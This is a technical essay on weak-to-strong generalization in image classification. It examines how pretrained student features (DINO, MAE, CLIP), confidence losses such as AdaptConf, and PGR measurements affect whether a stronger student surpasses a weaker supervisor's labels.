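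Stronger students are now available. A linear probe on *DINOv3* (2025) features identifies plant and animal species in iNaturalist 2021 with 89.8% accuracy. A student like that should also have a higher ceiling on ImageNet, which would make the gap between it and the AlexNet supervisor wider than any in the original experiment.

### How far the result extends

The original experiment has one supervisor, one dataset and two students. The CIFAR-10 runs add a second dataset but keep AlexNet as supervisor. AlexNet also labelled the kind of pictures it had trained on, and DINO's pretraining used ImageNet photographs without their labels, so ImageNet-C, with its noise and blur, is a harder test.

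Freezing the features saves compute, since each network processes each photograph only once, but it also restricts which of AlexNet's mistakes a student can copy. In an experiment with linear probes on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor some of a language model's features and the student all of them, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. AlexNet is somewhere between these cases, because its errors follow patterns but DINO's features may not make all of those patterns easy to reproduce. Fine-tuning the whole student would give it more freedom to fit them. On text, Burns and colleagues found similar trends with probes and with full fine-tuning, but they did not fine-tune the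 DINO networks.

A human supervisor's mistakes would differ from AlexNet's, and a future model might find them easier to copy. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to have learned so much about human behaviour that predicting a human's label could be as easy for them as giving the right answer. DINO had no comparable chance to learn how AlexNet labels photographs, so its students may have surpassed AlexNet partly because it was difficult to imitate.

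## Choosing the student: what pretrained visual features contribute

The student's features affect how easily it can imitate a weak supervisor. If those features make the true classes easy to separate but not the supervisor's mistakes, a simple classifier trained on the weak labels will learn the classes and reproduce few of the mistakes.

### A hundred birds and two features

Suppose a collection has 50 photographs of egrets, which are white, and 50 of herons, which are grey, with 20 of each taken in dim light. The weak supervisor mislabels the 20 dim egrets as herons and labels the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 80%.

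If a student's only feature is plumage colour, a linear probe on that feature must give all 50 white birds the same prediction. The supervisor has labelled 30 of them "egret" and 20 "heron", so the probe's loss is lowest when it gives each white bird a 60% probability of being an egret. The student then classifies all 100 birds correctly.

A second student has a feature for light (bright is 1, dim is 0) as well as the one for plumage (white is 1, grey is 0). A probe that answers "egret" whenever their sum exceeds 1.5 reproduces all 100 weak labels, including the 20 wrong ones, and scores 80%. Both students would score 100% if they trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 100% with one feature and 0% with two, although the second student has more information.

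Real features usually fall between these extremes. The light may affect them only faintly, so the probe needs large weights to use it. In a short training run, the probe will then learn to use the colour but make little use of the light, which is one reason stopping early can help.

Even ideal features cannot help if the supervisor's mistakes are too common. If 30 of the 50 egrets were in dim light, the supervisor would label most white birds "heron". It would score 70%, but the one-feature student would call every bird a heron and score 50%.

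A student can also copy one part of its supervisor's error without copying the rest. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work through a case in which the supervisor predicts a number from a noisy feature. Its predictions are on average 60% as large as the true values and contain random noise. Its mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from this shrinkage and 0.24 from the noise. The student's features contain the true number. The student learns the shrinkage, because it is a simple function of the true number, but does not learn the noise. Its mean squared error on new examples is 0.16.

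The student in this example also has many meaningless features, which let it fit the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly, noise included, but have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. A close fit to the weak labels during training therefore does not prove that the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes. The experimenter has to test for this on examples that the student did not train on.

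### Controlled errors in text experiments

The best controlled evidence for this explanation comes from text. In the probes on science questions, students kept the errors they could reproduce and averaged out random ones. Burns and colleagues also combined both kinds by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before they added the random errors.

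They then tried other patterns of error on several language tasks. Starting from correct labels, they flipped just enough to match the accuracy of a real weak model. They flipped labels either at random or on a chosen type of question: the longest, the shortest, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. All the label sets for a task were equally accurate, but the PGR varied widely.

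The pattern of errors also affected how soon students began to overfit. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, which is an easy rule to learn, students picked up the errors much sooner than with labels from a real weak model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the auxiliary confidence loss, PGR fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to an average of 0.046, with wide variation between tasks.

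The equivalent for images would be to print the supervisor's answer in the corner of each photograph. Few datasets contain a cue this obvious, but a watermark or a typical background can have a similar effect if the supervisor's mistakes correlate with it and the student's features capture it.

### What different kinds of pretraining provide

Pretraining methods differ in what they make easy to read from a picture. DINO only matches different views of a photograph. DINOv2 also hides patches of the picture and trains the network to predict their features, as *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) explains. A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the colours of the hidden patches. CLIP learns by matching photographs with their captions.

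In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, images and settings. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's features captured more about object categories and printed text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Two students that are equally accurate when trained on correct labels could therefore be prone to different mistakes. I would expect a DINO student to copy a supervisor's mistakes more readily if they occur on images with an unusual colour cast, while a CLIP student is probably at greater risk if they occur on images with a certain watermark.

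The choice between a linear probe and full fine-tuning also depends on the pretraining. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, reports that MAE does poorly when its features are frozen but fully catches up with DINO when the whole network is fine-tuned. The network contains the information, but a linear classifier cannot easily extract it.

| Pretraining | Evidence from training on correct labels | Likely risk with weak labels |
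|---|---|---|
| DINO | Good features for a linear probe; responsive to colour and style | Copying mistakes that follow colour or style |
| MAE | Poor with frozen features; equal to DINO after full fine-tuning | A low ceiling if frozen, and more freedom to copy mistakes if fine-tuned |
| CLIP | Captures object categories and printed text | Copying mistakes that follow text in the picture; leakage from captions |

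The last column is inferred, since both comparisons used correct labels. They indicate each student's likely best performance, but not how much of a supervisor's error the student would copy. Pretraining on class names is also a problem if those classes overlap with the task, because the network has already seen correct labels.

A direct test would pretrain one architecture in each of these ways, add a copy with no pretraining, and train them all on the same weak labels, both with probes and with full fine-tuning. The AlexNet experiment did not compare pretraining methods, since its two students shared one and differed in architecture. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, formed ten supervisor-student pairs from networks that include CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, and trained only the final layers. But these networks also differ in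 architecture and training data, so a difference between two pairs would be hard to attribute to the pretraining method.

Their theory gives a more precise idea of what better features might be. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. In the theory, the supervisor and the student both have enough information to recognise the animal, but the supervisor's features mix the animal with many details of the background. The student's features represent the background more simply, so the student needs fewer examples to learn which features matter.

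### Age estimation with one student and five supervisors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, ran weak-to-strong experiments on images but varied the supervisor rather than the student. The task was to estimate people's ages from UTKFace, a set of 23,708 photographs of faces. The student was always a linear probe on CLIP features, and the supervisors were probes on five ResNets of increasing depth.

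They wanted to know whether a student gains more when its features differ from the supervisor's. Their example is naming the make of a car. If the supervisor works from the shape of the body and has learned from a few noisy labels, its mistakes will be related to body shape. A student whose features capture the logo has no easy way to reproduce those mistakes, so they act like random noise. In an idealised model, the random part of the error changes as follows:

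$$\frac{\text{student's error}}{\text{supervisor's error}} = s + \frac{d}{N}(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the supervisor's feature directions that the student also has, $d$ is the number of directions in the student's features, and $N$ is the number of weakly labelled pictures. With $d = 400$ and $N = 20{,}000$, a student that shares a quarter of the directions keeps about 27% of the supervisor's random error, and one that shares three quarters keeps about 76%. Adding pictures reduces only the second term, so the error in the shared directions remains. The formula leaves out systematic mistakes, which do not come from noise in the supervisor's training labels.

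In artificial data, where Dong and colleagues could set the overlap directly, less overlap raised the PGR. They report the same trend on UTKFace, but their measure of overlap there has a serious flaw. CLIP produces 768 numbers for each photograph, whereas the ResNets produce 512 or 2,048, so the directions cannot be compared one by one. They instead lined up the two sets of directions with a random matrix, which contains no information about which directions correspond, so on average the measured overlap depends only on how many directions there are.

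The published figures support this. The last column below is the number of directions in the ResNet times CLIP's 443, divided by the length of the shorter list of features.

| Supervisor | Length of feature list | Directions | Published overlap | Calculated from sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
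| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The overlaps on UTKFace are therefore not evidence about whether CLIP and a ResNet represent the same things. A second experiment, with a DINOv2 student and coloured handwritten digits, has the same problem, because its published overlaps are within 8% of what the sizes alone would give, this time dividing by the longer list. In both experiments, the same student tended to recover more of the gap when supervised by the ResNets with 2,048 features. This may be only because those ResNets picked up more random error from their training labels, leaving more for the student to remove.

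The results on noise are more convincing. The PGR rose when Dong and colleagues added random errors to the ages or flipped some of the digit labels at random. It fell as the supervisor got more labelled examples, which should have made the supervisor's labels less noisy. A student seems able to remove random error on images, as on text.

### Students without pretraining

Several theoretical results show that a student trained from scratch can surpass its supervisor, so good pretrained features are not the only cause of weak-to-strong generalization. The convolutional student of Oh and colleagues, for example, starts from random weights and still corrects some of its supervisor's labels, because its architecture can learn features that the simpler supervisor cannot.

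In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a supervisor and student that both use random features and differ only in how many they have. In the most favourable case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other tasks or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes a case in which the supervisor and student can learn the same functions and differ only because training happens in two stages.

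These results seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialized student learns nothing useful, but the tasks differ. Yao and colleagues assumed a task with no simple linear or quadratic trend, to represent problems that a network cannot learn from scratch. Their result shows only that pretraining is necessary for tasks of that kind.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the quality of the student's features as adjustable. When the supervisor's training penalty is set optimally, only a student with good enough features can beat the supervisor. But some students also beat a supervisor trained with too strong a penalty, so a gain can come from correcting for the supervisor's poor tuning.

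These results are all theoretical and use artificial data. Guo and colleagues experimented on real images, training students on CIFAR-100 without pretraining. Good pretrained features can make the correct labels easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. They are probably the most useful way to do this in practice, but architecture, size and early stopping can have the same effect.

### Features, size and similarity

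Feature quality is hard to separate from size because larger pretrained models usually have better features too. Yao and colleagues came closest to separating them by testing series of language model snapshots. Size and architecture stayed the same within each series, so the later snapshots' success must have come from pretraining. Snapshots from a DINO or MAE run would be an inexpensive way to repeat the test on images.

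Across their language experiments, Goel and colleagues found that the more similar an untrained student's answers were to its supervisor's, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. However, similar models also tend to be similarly accurate, which leaves less to gain. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in gains that similarity accounts for, which drops from about 72% to 12%.

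Xue and colleagues used a measure closer to the feature-based explanation. They estimated which patterns the student's features could express and the supervisor's could not, because a student can learn the supervisor's failings on these patterns. Unlike the overlap on UTKFace, this measure compares how the two models represent the same examples, so it works when their features differ in length. It also requires no correct labels. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments with one fixed student and 150 supervisors on molecular data, and in two sets of text experiments with 22 and 28 supervisors. Among the smaller supervisors in the second text set, model size predicted that error poorly. They did not test the measure on images.

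### Choosing without correct labels

An experimenter can still estimate a student's ceiling by running a linear probe on a related task that has correct labels. If the real task is identifying little-known birds in photographs, the related task might be identifying well-known species photographed by the same cameras. The related task should be about as fine-grained as the real one, since features that separate birds from boats may not separate two kinds of egret.

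The next step is to train each candidate on part of the weak labels and measure how often it agrees with the supervisor on the rest. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time and a student agrees with it on 92% of new photographs, the student must repeat the supervisor's errors on at least 12% of the photographs, or at least 60% of the supervisor's mistakes. This calculation needs an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, perhaps from labelled examples held back when the supervisor was trained.

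Low agreement between student and supervisor is useful for choosing between candidates that do equally well on the related task. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two equally capable students, the one better at imitating the supervisor's labels will generalize worse. Low agreement is not a good sign by itself, because a student that guesses at random also disagrees with its supervisor.

The same caution applies to Xue and colleagues' label-free measure. It predicts how far a student will fall short of its own ceiling, so a student with no useful features would get a perfect score because its ceiling is too low to fall short of. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) also warns that this shortfall does not in general determine the student's error. The measure is better suited to choosing a supervisor for a given student, which is how Xue and colleagues tested it.

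If two candidates still seem equally good, I would choose the one whose pretraining data and method differ more from the supervisor's. For a first experiment, I would use a frozen DINO or CLIP network with a linear probe, which is quick to run and limits the mistakes the student can copy. An MAE student will probably need full fine-tuning, so its agreement with the supervisor on new photographs needs checking throughout training.

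## Choosing the loss: confidence terms on image tasks

The loss also affects how closely a student imitates its supervisor. A confidence loss reduces this imitation by mixing the student's own prediction into the target.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

For a photograph $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probabilities, $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's own prediction hardened to a single class. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is

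$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives little probability to the target. The first term trains the student to match the weak label, and the second increases its confidence in the class it already rates most likely. Adding them is equivalent to training on one blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f(x)$.

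Suppose the student assigns a dimly lit egret probabilities of 70% egret, 10% heron and 20% stork, and the supervisor's hard label is "heron". In naive training the target is 100% heron. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is half heron and half egret, so training still lowers the student's confidence in "egret" from 70% towards 50%. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is 75% egret, so training slightly raises the student's confidence in the right answer.

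Soft labels make it easier for the student to keep its answer. If the student predicts egret and the supervisor gives 55% to heron, 40% to egret and 5% to stork, then $\alpha = 0.5$ produces a target of 70% egret.

A student's early predictions are unreliable, so Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first 20% of training. The student could also become confident by putting everything in one class. To guard against this, they set the threshold for hardening so that half of each batch counted as "yes", since their text tasks had two equally common answers. This usually made little difference, but it helped considerably in a few settings. They consider this balancing practical only with few classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the simple alternative is to use the student's top class, but this leaves more risk of the same problem when a few classes dominate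 the photographs.

They also tried a loss that needs no threshold. Its target is the product of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For the egret with soft labels, the products are 0.28 for egret, 0.055 for heron and 0.01 for stork, so the target is 81% egret. In preliminary experiments, this loss beat naive training on two text tasks but did worse than the auxiliary confidence loss.

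On text tasks, the confidence loss made students agree with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not report testing it on ImageNet.

### AdaptConf and its printed formula

A fixed $\alpha$ gives the student's opinion the same weight on every photograph. Guo and colleagues proposed AdaptConf, which replaces $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta(x)$ calculated for each photograph. They wanted the student to rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the supervisor otherwise. The printed formula is

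$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x)))}{\exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))) + \exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x)))}$$

where $\hat f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's top class. The cross-entropy against a single class is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for it, so its exponential is 1 divided by that probability. If $p_{\text{own}}$ is the student's probability for its own top class and $p_{\text{weak}}$ its probability for the supervisor's, then

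$$\beta = \frac{1/p_{\text{own}}}{1/p_{\text{own}} + 1/p_{\text{weak}}} = \frac{p_{\text{weak}}}{p_{\text{weak}} + p_{\text{own}}}$$

For the dim egret, $\beta = 0.1/(0.1+0.7) = 0.125$, so the student's prediction gets an eighth of the weight and the wrong label gets the rest. If the student were more certain, with 90% on egret and 2% on heron, $\beta$ would fall to about 0.02. It reaches its maximum, 0.5, when the student and supervisor agree. As printed, the formula pushes the student hardest towards the weak label when the student disagrees most confidently, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intended.

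A missing minus sign in the exponents would explain this. With the sign restored, $\beta$ becomes $p_{\text{own}}/(p_{\text{own}}+p_{\text{weak}})$, which is 0.875 for the egret and never falls below 0.5.

| Loss, with the hard label "heron" | Weight on the student's prediction | Target for egret | Target for heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed weight, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
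| AdaptConf as printed | 0.125 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| AdaptConf with a minus sign | 0.875 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The published analysis of $\beta$ does not show which version produced the results. Guo and colleagues found that the share of pictures with $\beta = 0.5$ grew during training, but the share would grow under either version as the student and supervisor come to agree. The settings they list for two sets of experiments also include a threshold that is missing from the formula, so the code they ran may differ from the formula in other ways. In 2026, Yao and colleagues still cited the paper as a 2024 preprint, which is weak evidence that no corrected version has been published. Anyone reusing AdaptConf should check the sign in the released code.

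Even the loss as printed could help a little, because it sharpens soft labels where the student and supervisor agree, and these labels are more likely to be correct. For example, when both models rank "egret" first and the supervisor gives it 60%, the blended target is 80% egret. Training on sharpened soft labels without a confidence term would show whether this sharpening explains the gain.

### Results with weak labels only

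Guo and colleagues ran seven comparisons in which the student saw only the supervisor's soft labels, so plain distillation was the same as naive training. Five comparisons used CIFAR-100 students with no pretraining. The other two used a ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which they fine-tuned in full. All scores are percentages, and the supervisor's score on iNaturalist is calculated from the gain they report.

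| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Fixed weight | AdaptConf | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32x4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 74% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 84% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 63% | 72% |
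| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 48% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32x4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 70% | 84% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50, ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 62% | 68% |
| iNaturalist: ViT-B student | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 | 53% | 58% |

Every student surpassed its supervisor, and most of the improvement came without a confidence term. With ShuffleNet-V1 teaching ResNet32x4, plain distillation gained 5.52 points and AdaptConf gained 6.08. On ImageNet, the gains were 1.96 and 2.15 points. Plain distillation achieved about nine tenths of AdaptConf's gain in both cases.

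Because the gaps are narrow, AdaptConf's six extra percentage points of PGR on ImageNet amount to only 0.19 points of accuracy. The standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.17 points there and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images. Errors partly cancel when two students are tested on the same images, and AdaptConf scored highest of the three methods in all seven comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But careful tuning of one method can also produce a lead of a few tenths of a point.

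As on text, the benefit was largest where the supervisor was furthest behind. When MobileNet-V2 supervised ResNet50, it was 13.6 points below the student's ceiling, and AdaptConf added 1.35 points to plain distillation. With ShuffleNet-V1 and WRN-40-2, where the gap was only 4.8 points, AdaptConf added 0.21 points and the fixed weight did slightly worse than plain distillation.

### Did the supervisors label their own training pictures?

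The weak supervisors in Guo and colleagues' experiments probably labelled images they had been trained on. The paper describes no separate set of images for weak labelling, and its CIFAR-100 experiments follow earlier distillation work, in which teacher and student normally share a training set.

If so, the labels were probably much more accurate than the supervisors' test scores suggest. At its test accuracy of 72.40%, ShuffleNet-V1 would mislabel about 13,800 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures. If its accuracy on those pictures were 95%, a figure chosen for illustration, it would mislabel only 2,500. A high PGR would then be weak evidence that a student can overcome a weak supervisor's mistakes.

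Shared training pictures gave no student an unfair advantage in the comparison between losses, because all the students of a given supervisor learned from the same kind of labels. But if few of those labels were wrong, a confidence term had few errors to correct, and these experiments may understate its value.

### Runs that also used correct labels

Guo and colleagues claim in their abstract that their approach surpasses fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. They base this claim on runs in which the student had both the correct labels and the supervisor's labels. No student in the table above reached its ceiling.

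| Supervisor and student | Correct labels alone | With plain distillation | With fixed weight | With AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-50, ViT-B | 83.53 | 83.62 | 83.70 | 83.86 |
| iNaturalist: ViT-B student | 75.28 | 75.60 | 75.90 | 76.03 |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32x4 | 79.90 | 80.19 | 80.62 | 80.99 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 80.43 | 78.64 | 80.75 | 80.98 |

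These runs show that labels from a weaker model can usefully supplement correct ones, perhaps partly through the same effect as label smoothing. But the ViT-B reached only 82.51% on ImageNet with weak labels alone, compared with 83.86% with both kinds of label.

In the last row, plain distillation from MobileNet-V2 lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 1.79 points, even though ResNet50 also trained on the correct label for every picture. Another method, which makes the student match the teacher's internal features, lowered it to 75.92%. Only the two confidence losses did better than training on correct labels alone. Guo and colleagues suggest that the student's own predictions offset the teacher's bias. The confidence term may also simply reduce the weight given to a bad teacher. Rerunning plain distillation with a smaller weight on MobileNet-V2 would distinguish between the two explanations.

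*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, by Li, Chai and Heide, uses a weak teacher early in training and turns distillation off once the student has caught up. On ImageNet and CIFAR, the students reached set accuracy targets in as little as about a fifth of the usual number of epochs. The method is meant to speed up training, not to replace correct labels, but it is consistent with the MobileNet-V2 result, since a teacher can hold back a student that has overtaken it.

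The remaining experiments by Guo and colleagues produced small gains. When smaller ResNets taught larger ones on ImageNet or miniImageNet (a dataset for learning from a few examples per class), AdaptConf usually raised the student's score by 0.3 to 1.4 points over training without a teacher. In two of the four comparisons at the second, "meta-learning" stage of the miniImageNet training, the teacher scored higher than the student trained alone, so those two are ordinary distillation.

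They also corrupted some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and added a smaller network as teacher. On CIFAR-10, the student already scored 93.69% and 96.13% under two kinds of corruption. AdaptConf made no difference there, and the fixed weight lowered both scores by about a point. On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf raised the scores by 0.81 and 0.44 points.

### Later tests

The 2025 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* compares the two confidence losses more cleanly. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues used the DINO ViT-B/8 student and an AlexNet with a newly trained final layer to repeat the ImageNet experiment, in which AlexNet labels photographs it has not trained on. They ran the original code for both losses, so their results do not depend on how one reads the printed formula. Over ten experiments, AlexNet averaged 54.90% and the ceiling averaged 74.49%.

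| Training | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 66.83% | about 61% |
| Fixed-weight confidence loss | 68.26% | 68% |
| AdaptConf | 67.88% | 66% |
| Labels passed through DINO ResNet-50 first | 65.72% | 55% |

Both confidence losses improved on naive training by more than a point, across a gap of almost 20 points. The fixed weight did 0.38 points better than AdaptConf, reversing the order that Guo and colleagues found, but this difference is too small to declare either loss better in general.

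The losses helped less when AlexNet labelled unfamiliar pictures. Across three datasets of wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images, average accuracy was 46.78% with naive training, 47.21% with the fixed weight and 47.11% with AdaptConf. On the satellite images, naive training scored below the supervisor, and both confidence losses scored lower still. When Jeon and colleagues used several types of supervisor, which averaged 42.04%, students scored 42.80% with naive training, but only 41.18% with the fixed weight and 41.87% with AdaptConf, both below the supervisors' average.

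This is probably because the student's linear probe starts with random predictions and learns the class names from the weak labels alone. The confidence term reinforces the student's predictions, which soon become good enough to reinforce if the weak labels are mostly right, but are bad if the labels are mostly wrong. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) studies CLIP, which differs because it can already name classes before training on any weak labels.

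These losses also work poorly when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. Jeon and colleagues ran two text comparisons without unfamiliar data in which the ceiling was less than two points above the supervisor. Both confidence losses lowered the PGR, from 31% to about 17% in one comparison and from 53% to 27% or less in the other, although accuracy changed by at most about half a point.

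### When to add a confidence term

Naive training should come first, because it accounts for most of the gain in every successful image experiment so far. A confidence term is worth trying when the student's ceiling is probably at least ten points above the supervisor's accuracy, the supervisor labels familiar kinds of images, and no class dominates. Even then, the image results suggest an improvement of only one or two points, far less than the jump in PGR with the largest language models.

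When most labels are likely to be wrong, filtering them may be a better first step. On text tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Those tasks had two possible answers, so the thresholds would differ for a task with hundreds of classes.

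The weight on the student's prediction, $\alpha$, is difficult to choose without correct labels. Agreement with the supervisor on held-out images is the obvious label-free measure, but a confidence term is meant to reduce that agreement, so using it to tune $\alpha$ would favour naive training. One solution is to tune $\alpha$ on a related task that has correct labels and then keep it fixed. Guo and colleagues found that their results varied more with $\alpha$ than with AdaptConf's one setting, the temperature. That is the best practical argument for AdaptConf, provided the code has the right sign. Otherwise, raising $\alpha$ gradually to 0.5 is a reasonable default, with a naively trained student for comparison.

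## Supervising a vision-language classifier: CLIP and the zero-shot baseline

Unlike the DINO students, CLIP can classify images before training on any weak labels. On some tasks, its zero-shot accuracy is already higher than its supervisor's, so its final lead over the supervisor on those tasks is very little evidence of weak-to-strong generalization.

### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn images and text into lists of numbers of equal length, called embeddings. During pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs, CLIP learned to give each image and its paired text similar embeddings.

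To use CLIP as a classifier, an experimenter writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of an egret". CLIP then chooses the class whose description is most similar to the picture. If $r$ is the picture's embedding and $t_i$ the embedding of the description of class $i$, the probability of that class is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(r,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(r,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The cosine measures similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the egret description, 0.26 to the heron one and 0.20 to the stork one. With $\tau = 0.01$, CLIP assigns a probability of 88% to egret, 12% to heron and almost zero to stork.

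### Class prototype learning

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* trains CLIP on labels produced by weaker image classifiers. Its method, class prototype learning, keeps the image encoder frozen and trains one embedding per class, called a prototype. Each prototype starts as the text embedding of "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so training starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

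For each picture, the student compares the image embedding with all the prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities $p^s$. The supervisor's probabilities for the same picture are $p^w$. Training moves the prototypes to reduce

$$L = \sum_i p^w_i \log \frac{p^w_i}{p^s_i}$$

This loss is zero when the student reproduces the supervisor's soft label exactly. It has no confidence term, so any resistance to the supervisor's mistakes has to come from CLIP's features and the prototypes' initial values.

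The main tests used DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of common object in six styles. The team treated each style as a separate task. For clip art, they proceeded as follows:

1. The supervisor trained on 33,525 pictures with correct labels.
2. It then labelled 80% of the 14,604 test pictures, or about 11,700.
3. The student trained on four fifths of those, and the team used the rest to choose settings.
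4. For the ceiling, they trained CLIP on correct labels for the pictures that the supervisor had labelled.

The ceiling model was trained on only about a third as many labelled pictures as the supervisor, which probably makes the ceiling too low. But as printed, the procedure scores every model on the whole test set, including the pictures used to train the student and the ceiling model. This could be a slip in the notation, since the team had set aside a fifth of the test pictures. If it is not, the ceiling model had already seen the correct answers to most of its test, which may make the ceiling too high.

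### The DomainNet results

All scores are percentages, and the three probes use CLIP's image features.

| Style | Supervisor | Probe, hard labels | Probe, soft labels | Probe, confidence loss | Prototypes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 66.97 | 70.69 | 67.41 | 73.10 | 74.27 |
| Infograph | 31.71 | 30.55 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 46.14 | 50.84 |
| Painting | 67.90 | 64.90 | 68.28 | 66.92 | 71.80 | 72.24 |
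| Quickdraw | 46.70 | 45.59 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.96 | 49.92 |
| Real (photographs) | 85.10 | 82.69 | 83.66 | 84.00 | 85.41 | 85.34 |
| Sketch | 52.26 | 55.28 | 59.88 | 56.79 | 64.01 | 66.64 |

With ordinary cross-entropy on hard labels, the probe performed worse than its supervisor in five of the six styles. The confidence loss hurt performance most on Infograph and Quickdraw, where the supervisor was wrong more than half the time. Jeon and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with supervisors that averaged 42% accuracy. On DomainNet, AdaptConf avoided the collapse but did slightly worse on average than plain soft labels.

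Soft labels raised the probe's average from 57.66% to 61.07%, and prototypes raised it further to 64.74%. The second gain is probably due in part to the prototypes' starting point. But prompt tuning, which keeps the class names in the text and learns the words around them, averaged only 60.82% with soft labels, so access to the class names is not enough by itself to produce that gain. Starting the prototypes at random would show how much the starting point contributes.

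*LatteCLIP* (Cao, 2025) uses a similar design for another kind of noisy supervision, image descriptions written by a multimodal language model. CLIP did poorly when trained directly on the descriptions because it overfitted to their invented details. LatteCLIP instead combined prototypes with pseudo-labels, some of them from the original zero-shot model, which kept the student closer to what it had learned in pretraining.

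### Why PGR fails on the photographs

On the Real photographs, the ceiling is only 0.24 points above the supervisor. The student with prototypes gained 0.31 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 129%. PGR is −600% for the probe with soft labels and about −1,000% for the probe with hard labels, yet all three students are within three points of one another in accuracy.

The PGR here gives almost no information about how well the student learned. A ceiling 0.1 points lower would raise the first figure from 129% to 221%, and one 0.1 points higher would reduce it to 91%. Even if the score came from all 52,041 test photographs, its standard error would be about 0.16 points.

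A single task like this can also distort an average. The hard-label probe's six PGRs average −183%, almost entirely because of the photographs. Averaging the accuracies first and then calculating one PGR gives −10%, which more fairly describes a student that finished slightly below its supervisor. When the gap is only a point or two, it is better to give the accuracies and leave out the PGR.

### How much could CLIP already do?

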